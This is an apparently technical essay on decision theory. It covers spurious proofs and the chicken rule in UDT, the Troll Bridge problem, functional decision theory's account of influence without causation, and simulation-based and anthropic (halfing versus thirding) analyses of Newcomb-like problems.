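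In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012, writing as cousin_it) built an agent that gets its proofs from a separate search program. The agent checks each proof and acts on any valid one showing that some action is best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The search program looks only for a proof that action 1 is best and ignores proofs to the contrary. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent accepts it and gets 5. Checking that the proofs are valid is therefore not enough to protect the agent. This search program was designed to mislead the agent, but Slepnev noted that a careless design could have the same effect, such as one that first tried the actions that seemed likely to have short proofs.

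Dai's theory uses probabilities in place of proofs, but it has the same weakness. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition is 99 per cent sure that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. The agent takes action 2, and both beliefs are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. So you can't find a good mathematical intuition just by checking how often its statements are true.

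Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traced the problem to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will yield at least $7 is safe, because it then takes that action, which makes the theorem's premise true. An agent that looks for the best action must also rely on theorems about actions it won't take. The problem remains even if an agent takes the $10 by default and switches only if it can prove that something else is better. It can still prove that taking the $10 would yield $1 and switch to the $5, which makes what it proved vacuously true because it never takes the $10.

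### Uncertainty and exploration

Perhaps the agent knows too much about itself. An agent that is certain it won't take an action can't use EDT's rule to calculate that action's expected utility, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Real machines sometimes malfunction, so a realistic agent could give every action at least a small probability.

This makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then many other things would probably go wrong too. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and it keeps going left even if the right-hand path is better.

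Another approach is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random, at moments it can't foresee, so that it learns the results from experience. This is called epsilon-exploration, after the small probability of a random act. It corrects many bad expectations, but it can mislead an agent that faces a predictor, because an unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of applying for work as a security guard when the interviewer can read your source code. If you steal only as a random experiment, the theft may do you no harm, since the interviewer couldn't foresee it. If you learn from this that stealing benefits you and adopt it as a policy, nobody will hire you.

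The same thing happens in Nesov's program. Suppose agent() usually takes one box, and agent() and agent2() each make rare, random departures independently. When agent() takes both boxes, agent2() has nearly always predicted one, so the agent gets $1,001,000. From this it learns to take both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. In reply to a similar proposal, Slepnev said that all the copies would have to share a source of randomness. Someone would then have to point out the copies, which proof search was supposed to do.

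### Doing what you have proved you won't do

A better defence came in Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from an idea worked out with Nesov. The agent uses an oracle that can tell whether a formal system S proves a given statement, and follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves would follow from it.
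3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev called step 1 playing chicken with the universe, and it is usually called the chicken rule. If S is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the agent never has to use the rule. If S did prove that the agent won't take one box, the agent would take one box, and S would have proved something false. The same argument applies to every other action, so there is no action that S can prove the agent won't take. S also can't prove which action the agent will take, since that would rule out the others.

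This blocks spurious proofs. In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the world program that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Suppose S could also prove that taking one box yields $42. The two payoffs would contradict each other, so S could prove that the agent doesn't take one box, which we have just ruled out. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. By the same reasoning, it takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. The result no longer depends on a limit on proof length or on the order in which the agent examines proofs.

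The solution gives the agent no answer when S can't prove a payoff for every action, which Slepnev said in the comments often happens in games between players who are not alike. A Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs is easy, but Slepnev had no good account of one in which the payoffs differ.

The protection also applies only when an agent reasons about itself. The procedure in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has a version of the chicken rule built in, because if it proved that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and would then choose that policy. The procedure can still go wrong when it evaluates a program that has no such rule. Suppose High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1, and the program always returns "Low". It is provable in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Med, and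 therefore also that if it returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. Depending on the order in which the procedure considers the policies, it may name Med as the program's best choice. The paper raises the question of whether it makes sense to speak of what would happen if such a program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to a new difficulty, which Sam Eisenstat found in the problem now called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses and the system of arithmetic it reasons with is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. Almost nobody doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should be able to cross safely.

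Suppose the agent uses the procedure with the built-in chicken rule and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose B is provable and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can prove that staying gets it 0. It would cross only if it had also proved a payoff for crossing that was at least as good.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, from which it follows that it doesn't cross. But it does cross, and arithmetic can prove that too. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
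4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, as B states.

So if B is provable, B is true. Löb's theorem then makes B provable, and the agent stays where it is.

An agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for not crossing the bridge, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up looks wrong, because it reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

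Weighing risks doesn't help. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, is certain of anything it has proved, and follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, performing any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent has proved that crossing gets −10, staying has the higher expected utility, so only the rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again becomes certain that crossing gets −10. It refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it thinks faulty logic is, and it would refuse even if an explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit. The same argument applies to random exploration if the agent reasons logically and the troll punishes exploratory crossings.

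An agent may prove that the $10 is worthless if it lacks the chicken rule, but an agent that follows the rule may still prove that a safe bridge would explode.

### Attempts at a repair

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, considered several ways for an agent to escape the Troll Bridge argument. One is to follow its proofs less strictly. Demski thought this needed a better justification, because reasoning more carefully is usually an improvement, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

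A more direct solution is to separate what the agent expects to happen if it crosses from what it can infer by assuming that it crosses. The agent could then cross even after proving that crossing is bad, so step 2 of the argument would fail. Eisenstat at first took Troll Bridge as support for such a decision theory. Demski objects that if the two expectations differ, someone can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Demski reports that this objection largely persuaded Eisenstat.

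Demski proposes calculating the two expectations separately but constraining them so that they come to agree in the situations the agent actually meets. They could still differ when the agent supposes it has proved that crossing is bad. Under that supposition, the agent might cross anyway for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The step that uses Löb's theorem then can't be reached, so the agent never proves that crossing is bad, and both expectations can stay at 10. Demski described what such a theory should do but had not constructed one, and did not expect it to handle counterfactual mugging.

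In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious, related obstacle for earlier work on this question, which used agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but had not shown that such agents do keep their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Moving from proofs to probabilities helps with that question, but it is not enough to get an agent across the troll's bridge, because the agent also refuses to cross in the version with probabilities.

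## Whether dependence without causation counts as influence

Slepnev's agent has to prove that the prediction depends on its decision, and some of the proofs it might find are misleading. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) instead starts with a map of everything that depends on its decision function and uses it to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* and argued that a choice can make a difference to a prediction without causing it.

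### The formula and the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both display 7336 because both compute addition.

Causal dependence is a special case of dependence. For example, a scribe copying down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Coincidence doesn't count as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

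In matching notation, CDT and FDT recommend the act a that maximises:

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities and G is its graph of what depends on what. The do operator stands for the same kind of outside intervention that defined CDT earlier, which changes only what lies downstream in the graph. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent can use this variable before knowing its value.

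A CDT agent therefore intervenes on a physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of a function. A CDT agent also updates its probabilities on the observation x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing. Like an updateless agent, the FDT agent still gives weight to situations in which it would have seen something else.

For Newcomb's problem, the graph has two branches:

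```
decision function → act → payoff
decision function → prediction → opaque box → payoff
```

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Setting the function's output to "one box" changes the act and also makes the opaque box 99 per cent likely to be full, so it is worth $990,000. Setting it to "both" makes the box 99 per cent likely to be empty, so it is worth $11,000. A causal theorist would draw much the same graph, with the agent's predisposition in place of the decision function, but would intervene lower down, on the act. That intervention leaves the contents of the box unchanged.

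EDT also gives $990,000 and $11,000, so Newcomb's problem can't show whether FDT responds to anything more than evidence.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is meant to separate the two. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. People with the lesion get the cancer 99 per cent of the time and people without it 1 per cent of the time. You can't tell whether you have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

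Sjölander describes this as confounding, where a common cause makes two things go together although neither affects the other. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers can expect $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000, as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT therefore gives up smoking, while a follower of CDT smokes. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion affects the agent's preferences, and so which decision function it runs, but doesn't depend on what that function returns.

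Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal theorist can accept. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, but she would refuse one not to smoke, because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival. So the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions. The test doesn't show that the difference still matters after the prediction, which is when CDT and FDT disagree.

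The example is seriously flawed, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. Also, an EDT follower who notices a craving already has evidence of the lesion before deciding whether to smoke, an argument known as the tickle defence.

They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or you have termites and won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that the house has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse. A policy of paying affects who gets letters but not who gets termites, and it costs an average of $1,000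 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of termites.

### The argument for influence

The argument that an agent influences the prediction in Newcomb's problem has three premises:

1. The agent's act and the prediction carry out the same function.
2. By choosing, the agent settles what the function returns.
3. Whatever depends on what the function returns is within the agent's control.

A causal theorist can grant that the act and the prediction share a function and still deny that the agent controls the prediction, because on that view controlling something means causing it. The usual support is the dominance argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance compares acts while holding something fixed, and the theories differ on what to hold fixed, so the test isn't neutral. Taking both boxes dominates if you hold the prediction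 fixed, but taking one box dominates if you hold fixed the link between the prediction and the function. Their reply stops the dominance argument from settling the question, but it doesn't show which comparison an agent should make.

### Five predictors

Suppose first that the predictor runs the agent's own code. The same function then literally produces both the act and the prediction.

The case of a predictor that runs different but equivalent code is nearly as easy. Two sorting programs can go through different steps and always return the same list, so they compute the same function if a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. But matching on a single input is not enough. A rock with "one box" painted on it matches a one-boxing agent on Newcomb's problem, and nobody thinks the agent controls the paint. The predictor's code must be code that would still have matched if the agent's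 function had returned "both".

In the next case, the predictor proves a theorem about the agent's code without running it. The premise about a shared function is now false as worded, because the predictor never computes the function. FDT can still handle this case, because a sound proof of what the function returns still depends on what it returns. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model to be a simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper.

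This predictor is a bigger problem for another defence of FDT. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that an accurate predictor must model the agent's decision procedure, much as you need to know that a calculator adds to predict its answer to 34 + 42. It then argues that the agent can't know whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. A commenter replied that the predictor might analyse your brain carefully and never simulate you. FDT's advice would be the same, but there would be no simulated agent that you might be.

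A fourth predictor uses a rough model of the agent, as a shrewd judge of character does. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this weakens the dependence without removing it. Let q be the probability that the prediction would match whatever the function returned, and suppose that otherwise the box's contents would be the same whatever it returned. Returning "one box" then raises the probability of the million by q, so it is worthwhile when q is above the earlier threshold of 0.001. As in counterfactual mugging, a good track record doesn't guarantee that q is high enough.

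*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) says that an agent facing a shrewd human predictor should usually take both boxes, because gut instinct is too limited to detect a conditional policy such as "one box only if you can tell". With the standard prizes, that advice is right only if q is below one in a thousand, which seems low for a shrewd person.

The last predictor uses only a correlate of the agent's choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. Nothing in this prediction process computes the agent's decision function, so an agent following FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people work like this, and that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

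But a Scot who knows how this predictor works will find the million there and can take both boxes for $1,001,000. Even EDT recommends this, because the Scot learns nothing about the box by choosing, like the philosophy student whose predictor asks only about her degree. People may favour taking one box because they assume the predictor has noticed something about them that they couldn't tell it themselves.

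MacAskill also mentions a predictor that goes by your past behaviour. This case is harder to classify, because your earlier choices came from the same decision function working on other inputs, and it is unclear whether they depend on what the function returns now.

If there is influence without causation, it doesn't require a simulation. It weakens as the prediction depends less on what the function returns, and it stops where the predictor uses only facts that would have been the same whatever the function returned. Critics of functional decision theory (FDT) attack this counterfactual, which supposes that the function could have returned something else.

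### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A function's output is a mathematical fact. If an FDT agent's function returns "one box", the agent can evaluate "both" only by supposing that the function returns "both", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probability of anything under such a supposition.

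Mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but in such proofs, as for Slepnev's agent, a provably false assumption implies every statement. The false assumption that FDT recommends taking both boxes would therefore imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

If the agent refuses to draw those conclusions, Schwarz points out, it will presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function doesn't return "both". Being certain of the axioms but not of what they entail violates the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether the function would still have returned the same outputs in other problems if it had returned something else in this one. Without an answer, we can't tell whether a prediction based on past choices depends on the agent's decision.

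*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how open the question is by listing five readings of "6288 + 1048 is not 7336". On one reading, no number equals itself; on another, addition has an exception for that pair; on a third, the numeral 1048 stands for some other number. Similarly, "FDT recommends both boxes" could describe a one-off exception or mean that the whole procedure is different.

The note suggests ruling out every supposition that leads to a contradiction, which would leave only what FDT recommends. But FDT reaches its recommendation by comparing the alternatives, so it can't use that recommendation to rule any of them out.

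Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general account of how to reason from suppositions that may be impossible. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although its falsity may well be a contradiction, and that people have some ability to think about how others predict them. The comparison with an open conjecture is only partly apt, because an FDT agent may be almost certain that it will take one box and still has to suppose that it will take two.

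Yudkowsky and Soares supply the graph in advance. The agent then recalculates only what lies downstream of the altered output, so a logically impossible supposition about that output no longer implies everything. But someone has to decide where the arrows go. For causal graphs, Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer the arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a counterpart for subjunctive dependence perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory (FDT). Until someone solves it, the arrow from the decision function to the prediction represents the belief that the prediction depends on the function but gives no independent reason for it.

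They also argue that CDT is no better off. They say that imagining a different act while holding the decision function fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when they consider taking one box, they imagine that the function returns "one box" and the predictor has made a mistake.

Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". Such agents are possible, so the supposition doesn't require any mathematics to be false. It would work in Newcomb's problem because the kind of agent you are helps to cause the prediction. It would work less well for two people on opposite sides of the universe who came to reason alike with no common history. Supposing that you are a different kind of agent gives no reason to suppose that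 the other person is too. In their case, influence through a shared function would have to be something more than causation by a disposition.

### Which processes compute the same function

MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator is working out the negative of each answer. If it means "positive", the calculator is doing ordinary arithmetic in another notation. The physical process is the same either way. If the same is true of predictors, the advice to take one box depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols. Under a looser standard for what counts as the same algorithm, some part of the US economy might happen to match your decision process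 under some reading, and FDT would then require you to deliberate as though you controlled it.

*Pragmatic FDT* replaces the question of whether two algorithms are the same with one that an agent can investigate. The agent does the following:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and what that is worth.
2. It looks for processes that match its own decision process once inputs and outputs are suitably relabelled.
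3. For each match, it finds the best policy on the assumption that the other process will follow suit, weighted by the probability that the match is real.
4. It adopts that policy if it beats the CDT option, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

The two calculators match under a relabelling that swaps the signs, and it no longer matters which of them is "really" adding. This approach handles the foreign calculator well, because a change of notation doesn't alter how much money is in the box. Nobody has found a usable match with the US economy, so the agent ignores it.

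It is less clear when a correlation between programs counts as real dependence. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose that, in the smoking lesion problem, a program checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. If your decision function returns "don't smoke", that is evidence about what this program returned. An agent that treats such correlations as dependence will give up smoking, which is the result FDT was supposed to avoid.

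*Pragmatic FDT* answers that a claimed predictor can be tested with randomised trials. An experimenter would change how some people decide, without changing their genes, and see whether the predictions change too. They will change only if the predictor models decisions rather than reading genes or lesions, so the distinction between predictors is testable. But the experimenter has to change people before the predictor examines them, so the trial measures an ordinary causal effect of their decision procedures, which causal theorists already accept. The trial can't show that a choice made after the prediction influences it.

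MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly between similar cases. Suppose some physical state S causes people to take one box and also causes money to be in the box. A follower of FDT treats this like the lesion case and takes both boxes. Now suppose S has its effect through someone who looks at S and fills the box accordingly. If that counts as a prediction, FDT advises taking only one. In a long series of cases where this person understands less and less of what they are doing, a tiny change would at some point reverse the advice.

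A defender of FDT can reply that what matters is whether S is a mere correlate of the decision or the brain state that carries it out, not whether a person is added, since a person or a machine can read either one. Some cases fall between the two, but if dependence comes in degrees, the value of taking one box changes gradually along the series. The advice switches where that value crosses the value of taking both, just as EDT's advice switches when the predictor's accuracy crosses 0.5005. The objection is stronger against a version of FDT in which two processes either share a function or don't. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts the switch and adds that it happens twice, since an agent clever enough to tell when it is in the simulation should take one box there and both in reality.

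### Doing without influence

One can recommend taking one box without claiming any influence over the prediction. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, starts from a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

| | Past and laws determine that you keep it down | They don't |
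|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Standard CDT recommends raising your arm, because that is better in both columns and you can't affect the past or the laws. But if you raise your arm, you are certain to be in the right-hand column and lose $1, and if you keep it down, you are certain to win $1. Kment concludes that you should evaluate an act only on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts you can't affect.

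You should therefore use EDT if you are certain that such facts determine your act, CDT if you are certain that they don't, and a weighted average if you are unsure. So in Newcomb's problem, a convinced determinist should take one box, even though the choice has no effect on the prediction. The drawback is that it makes no difference whether a predictor simulates people or reads their genes, as long as the two forecasts are equally good evidence given everything the determinist knows.

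*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) goes further and denies that choices change anything. In its view, we are like passengers turning a steering wheel that isn't attached to the car, and what feels like deciding is finding out which world we live in. With a perfect predictor, there are only two possible worlds, one in which we take one box and are rich and one in which we take both and are poor, so we can analyze the choice without causal diagrams or impossible suppositions.

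This is an attractive way to treat perfect predictors, but it has difficulty with the smoking lesion. The post recommends smoking and says that the causal story makes no difference. Yet if deciding is only finding out, deciding to smoke is finding out that you probably have the lesion. The lesion reduces the value of your prospects by $980,000, so smoking can be the better choice only if learning that you smoke raises the probability of the lesion by less than about 0.001. That requires holding the probability of the lesion nearly fixed while varying the choice, as a causal theorist would.

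One commenter also objected that people, dogs and driverless cars plainly do decide and steer, and that an argument against this would equally imply that jumbo jets don't exist. That seems right about ordinary choices. A driver's deliberation helps determine where the car goes, even if physics determined the deliberation.

The deflationary view is stronger when applied to the output of a function. When a calculator adds 6288 and 1048, its circuits determine what appears on its display, but they don't make the sum 7336. In the same way, your deliberation determines what your body does. To say that it also determines what the predictor computed yesterday, you have to identify yourself with the function, not just with the instance now facing the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, and say that they speak of a shared one only to simplify the exposition.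 *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes a stronger claim about a predictor that simulates you. It says of the real and simulated agents that "you are both of them, at different times". If so, you chose before the box was filled, and your choice in the simulation caused the prediction in the ordinary way.

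## Whether you might be the predictor's simulation

If Omega predicts you by running a copy of you, and you can't tell whether you are the copy, your choice may cause the prediction. A follower of CDT would then have an ordinary causal reason to take one box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in a November 2005 blog post, and Neal (2006) made it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

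### One choice with two possible effects

The argument has three steps:

1. To predict you almost perfectly, Omega must simulate your thoughts in detail, along with the room, the boxes and anything else that could affect your decision.
2. The simulated person thinks what you think and sees what you see, so you can't tell which of the two you are.
3. If you are the simulated person, your choice determines whether Omega puts the million in the real opaque box.

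Aaronson calls a task like the one in step 1 "you-complete", by analogy with a term from complexity theory. Predicting this one choice may take as much detail as predicting everything else about you.

The effect of your choice depends on which person you are:

| | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| You are the real person | The real person gets $1,000 less |
| You are the simulation | The real person gets $1,000,000 more |

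If you think the two are equally likely, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If you might be the predictor's simulation, taking both boxes is no longer the dominant choice, because it is worse if you are the simulation. You influence either the act or the prediction, but you don't know which, whereas a follower of FDT claims to influence both at once.

A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable instances you are. The $499,500 assumes that you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, but taking one box can be better even if you are much less likely to be the simulation. If s is your probability of being the simulation, taking one box is better when s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, so s only has to exceed 1/1,001. A follower of CDT who takes both boxes therefore has to be at least about 99.9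 per cent sure of being real.

### Hearing "tails" in a simulation

In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega has to predict what you would do if it told you the coin had landed tails. If it does this by simulating you, the simulated person also hears "tails". So exactly one person hears "tails" whether the coin lands tails, when it is the real person, or heads, when it is the simulated one. Hearing "tails" therefore gives you no evidence about the coin, and you should still give heads a probability of one half.

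If you are real, paying costs the real person $100. If you are the simulation, it gets the real person $10,000. The expected gain is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

So a follower of CDT pays, and expects the same gain that the policy of paying had before the toss. But it pays because it doesn't know how the coin landed, whereas an updateless agent pays even when it knows the coin landed tails. If something convinced the CDT follower that it was real, it would keep the $100.

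Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest. If that honesty extends to what Omega tells the simulated person, then nobody hears "tails" unless the coin really landed tails. You could then infer that you are real, and the argument for paying would fail. The argument works only if Omega's honesty covers real people but not simulated ones.

### Halfing and thirding

An even split is natural when each possible world contains the same number of instances, or when there is just one world with two instances in it. In other cases, philosophers disagree about how to divide credence. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is one half,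 because she was certain to wake either way and so has learned nothing. Thirders say it is one third, because on average only one in three awakenings follows heads.

Cooper and colleagues found the same structure in a Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose this predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates you and goes by what the simulation does. It is then right half the time on heads and always on tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of one half and splits that between the real person and the simulation, so the chance of being simulated is one quarter. A thirder treats "real on heads", "real on tails" and "simulated on tails" as equally likely, so the chance is one third. The advantage of taking one box is:

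- halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250
- thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Thirding and halfing both favour taking one box here, but they can disagree when the prizes are different. If the clear box holds $400,000, then judged beforehand, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000. Thirding still favours taking one box, by about $66,667, but halfing favours taking both, by $50,000.

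Halfing can also make an agent pay too much. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega asks for $15,000 instead of $100, and always runs its simulation before tossing the coin, so that there are two instances of the agent on tails and one on heads. A policy of paying loses $2,500 on average, and a thirder refuses. A halfer assigns probability one half to heads but only one quarter to being real, so paying seems to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $15,000 = $1,250.

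Thirding avoids these mistakes by making the probability of being in a situation proportional to the expected number of instances in it. CDT then counts the effect of each instance's choice as often as that choice occurs. In the example with $400,000, there are 1.5 instances on average, and the thirder's $66,667 is the policy's $100,000 advantage divided by 1.5. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that an agent who uses thirding and CDT always accepts the ex ante optimal policy if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent.

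Thirding has a well-known problem outside decision theory. It treats your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Suppose one theory of the universe predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another, equally plausible, predicts ten. A consistent thirder should think the first a trillion times more likely, and almost no experiment could change that. Neal's 2006 paper proposes taking account of everything you remember, but only as evidence that somebody has those memories. In the Sleeping Beauty problem this also gives one third, because two awakenings offer two chances for somebody to have exactly these experiences. A perfect simulation has the same experiences as the real person in every detail, so it doesn't add a second chance. For a predictor that sometimes runs one, the rule would give the halfer's answer.

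### Why counting simulations misleads

Even for a thirder, running more simulations does not necessarily make your choice more likely to decide the prediction. Suppose a predictor runs 1,000 simulations but uses only the first. You are almost certainly simulated, but the chance that you are the simulation that counts is only 1/1,001, the same as the chance that you are real. With the usual prizes, taking one box is still better, though only by about $998 on average. If the clear box held $2,000,000, taking both would be better. Someone who concluded that their choice almost certainly decides the million, because they are almost certainly a simulation, would take one box and get $1,000,000 instead of $2,000,000.

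Even when the predictor uses every simulation, a single choice may not matter. Neal's 2026 paper considers a predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly, so it runs three simulations with some randomness in each and goes with the majority. Let p be the probability that each instance of you takes one box. You are a simulation with probability 3/4, and your choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is

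3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

If every instance is certain to take one box, the other two simulations never disagree, and you would do $250 better by taking both. The advantage of taking both is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, which is also the best policy judged beforehand. That policy is worth $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that a follower of CDT may have reason to choose at random.

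The formula also gives −$250 when p is zero. If you expect every instance to take both boxes, your vote can't change the majority, so you have no reason to take one box. CDT therefore accepts a policy of always taking both, which is worth $1,000. A follower of CDT had to take one box when there was one simulation, but with three it may settle on a policy worth $1,000,000 or one worth $1,000, depending on what it expects itself to do.

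### When CDT accepts the best policy

Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no better option. Cooper and colleagues asked when the ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and has suitable self-locating beliefs, including in cases where nobody runs a simulation.

Their main example adds a complication to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Her twin Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first decision before she makes the second. Dorothea gets 2 units of utility if she defects, and 3 units if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

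1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly how Theodora would behave if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. So Dorothea can reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and give herself a probability of 1/7 of being real. CDT then accepts three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility, judged beforehand |
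|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, but the middle one is the worst. Under the middle policy, cooperating and defecting have equal expected effects, so an agent who expects to follow it sees no reason to change.

The same pattern holds whenever the behaviour of everything that depends on the agent can be reproduced by sampling a fixed number of the agent's choices and applying some rule to them. This is possible exactly when one can write the dependence as a polynomial in the probabilities of all the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. Theodora's formula contains a minus sign, but it qualifies because it equals (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³, where 1 − p is the probability that Dorothea defects. In such cases, CDT with thirding accepts a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any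 act would begin to raise its ex ante value, so it always accepts the ex ante optimal policy. This holds because, when an agent shifts its policy slightly, two instances are much less likely to change their acts than one is. The value of the shift is therefore close to the sum of the effects of changing one act at a time, and CDT measures those effects.

If the dependence doesn't take this form but is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it more and more closely. Some of the policies that CDT accepts in these models approach the best ones. If the dependence is also differentiable, a model only has to match it for small changes in policy. Cooper and colleagues also give a version without simulations, in which the agent's probability of being some part of the world depends on a weight that reflects how that part's behaviour responds to the agent's policy.

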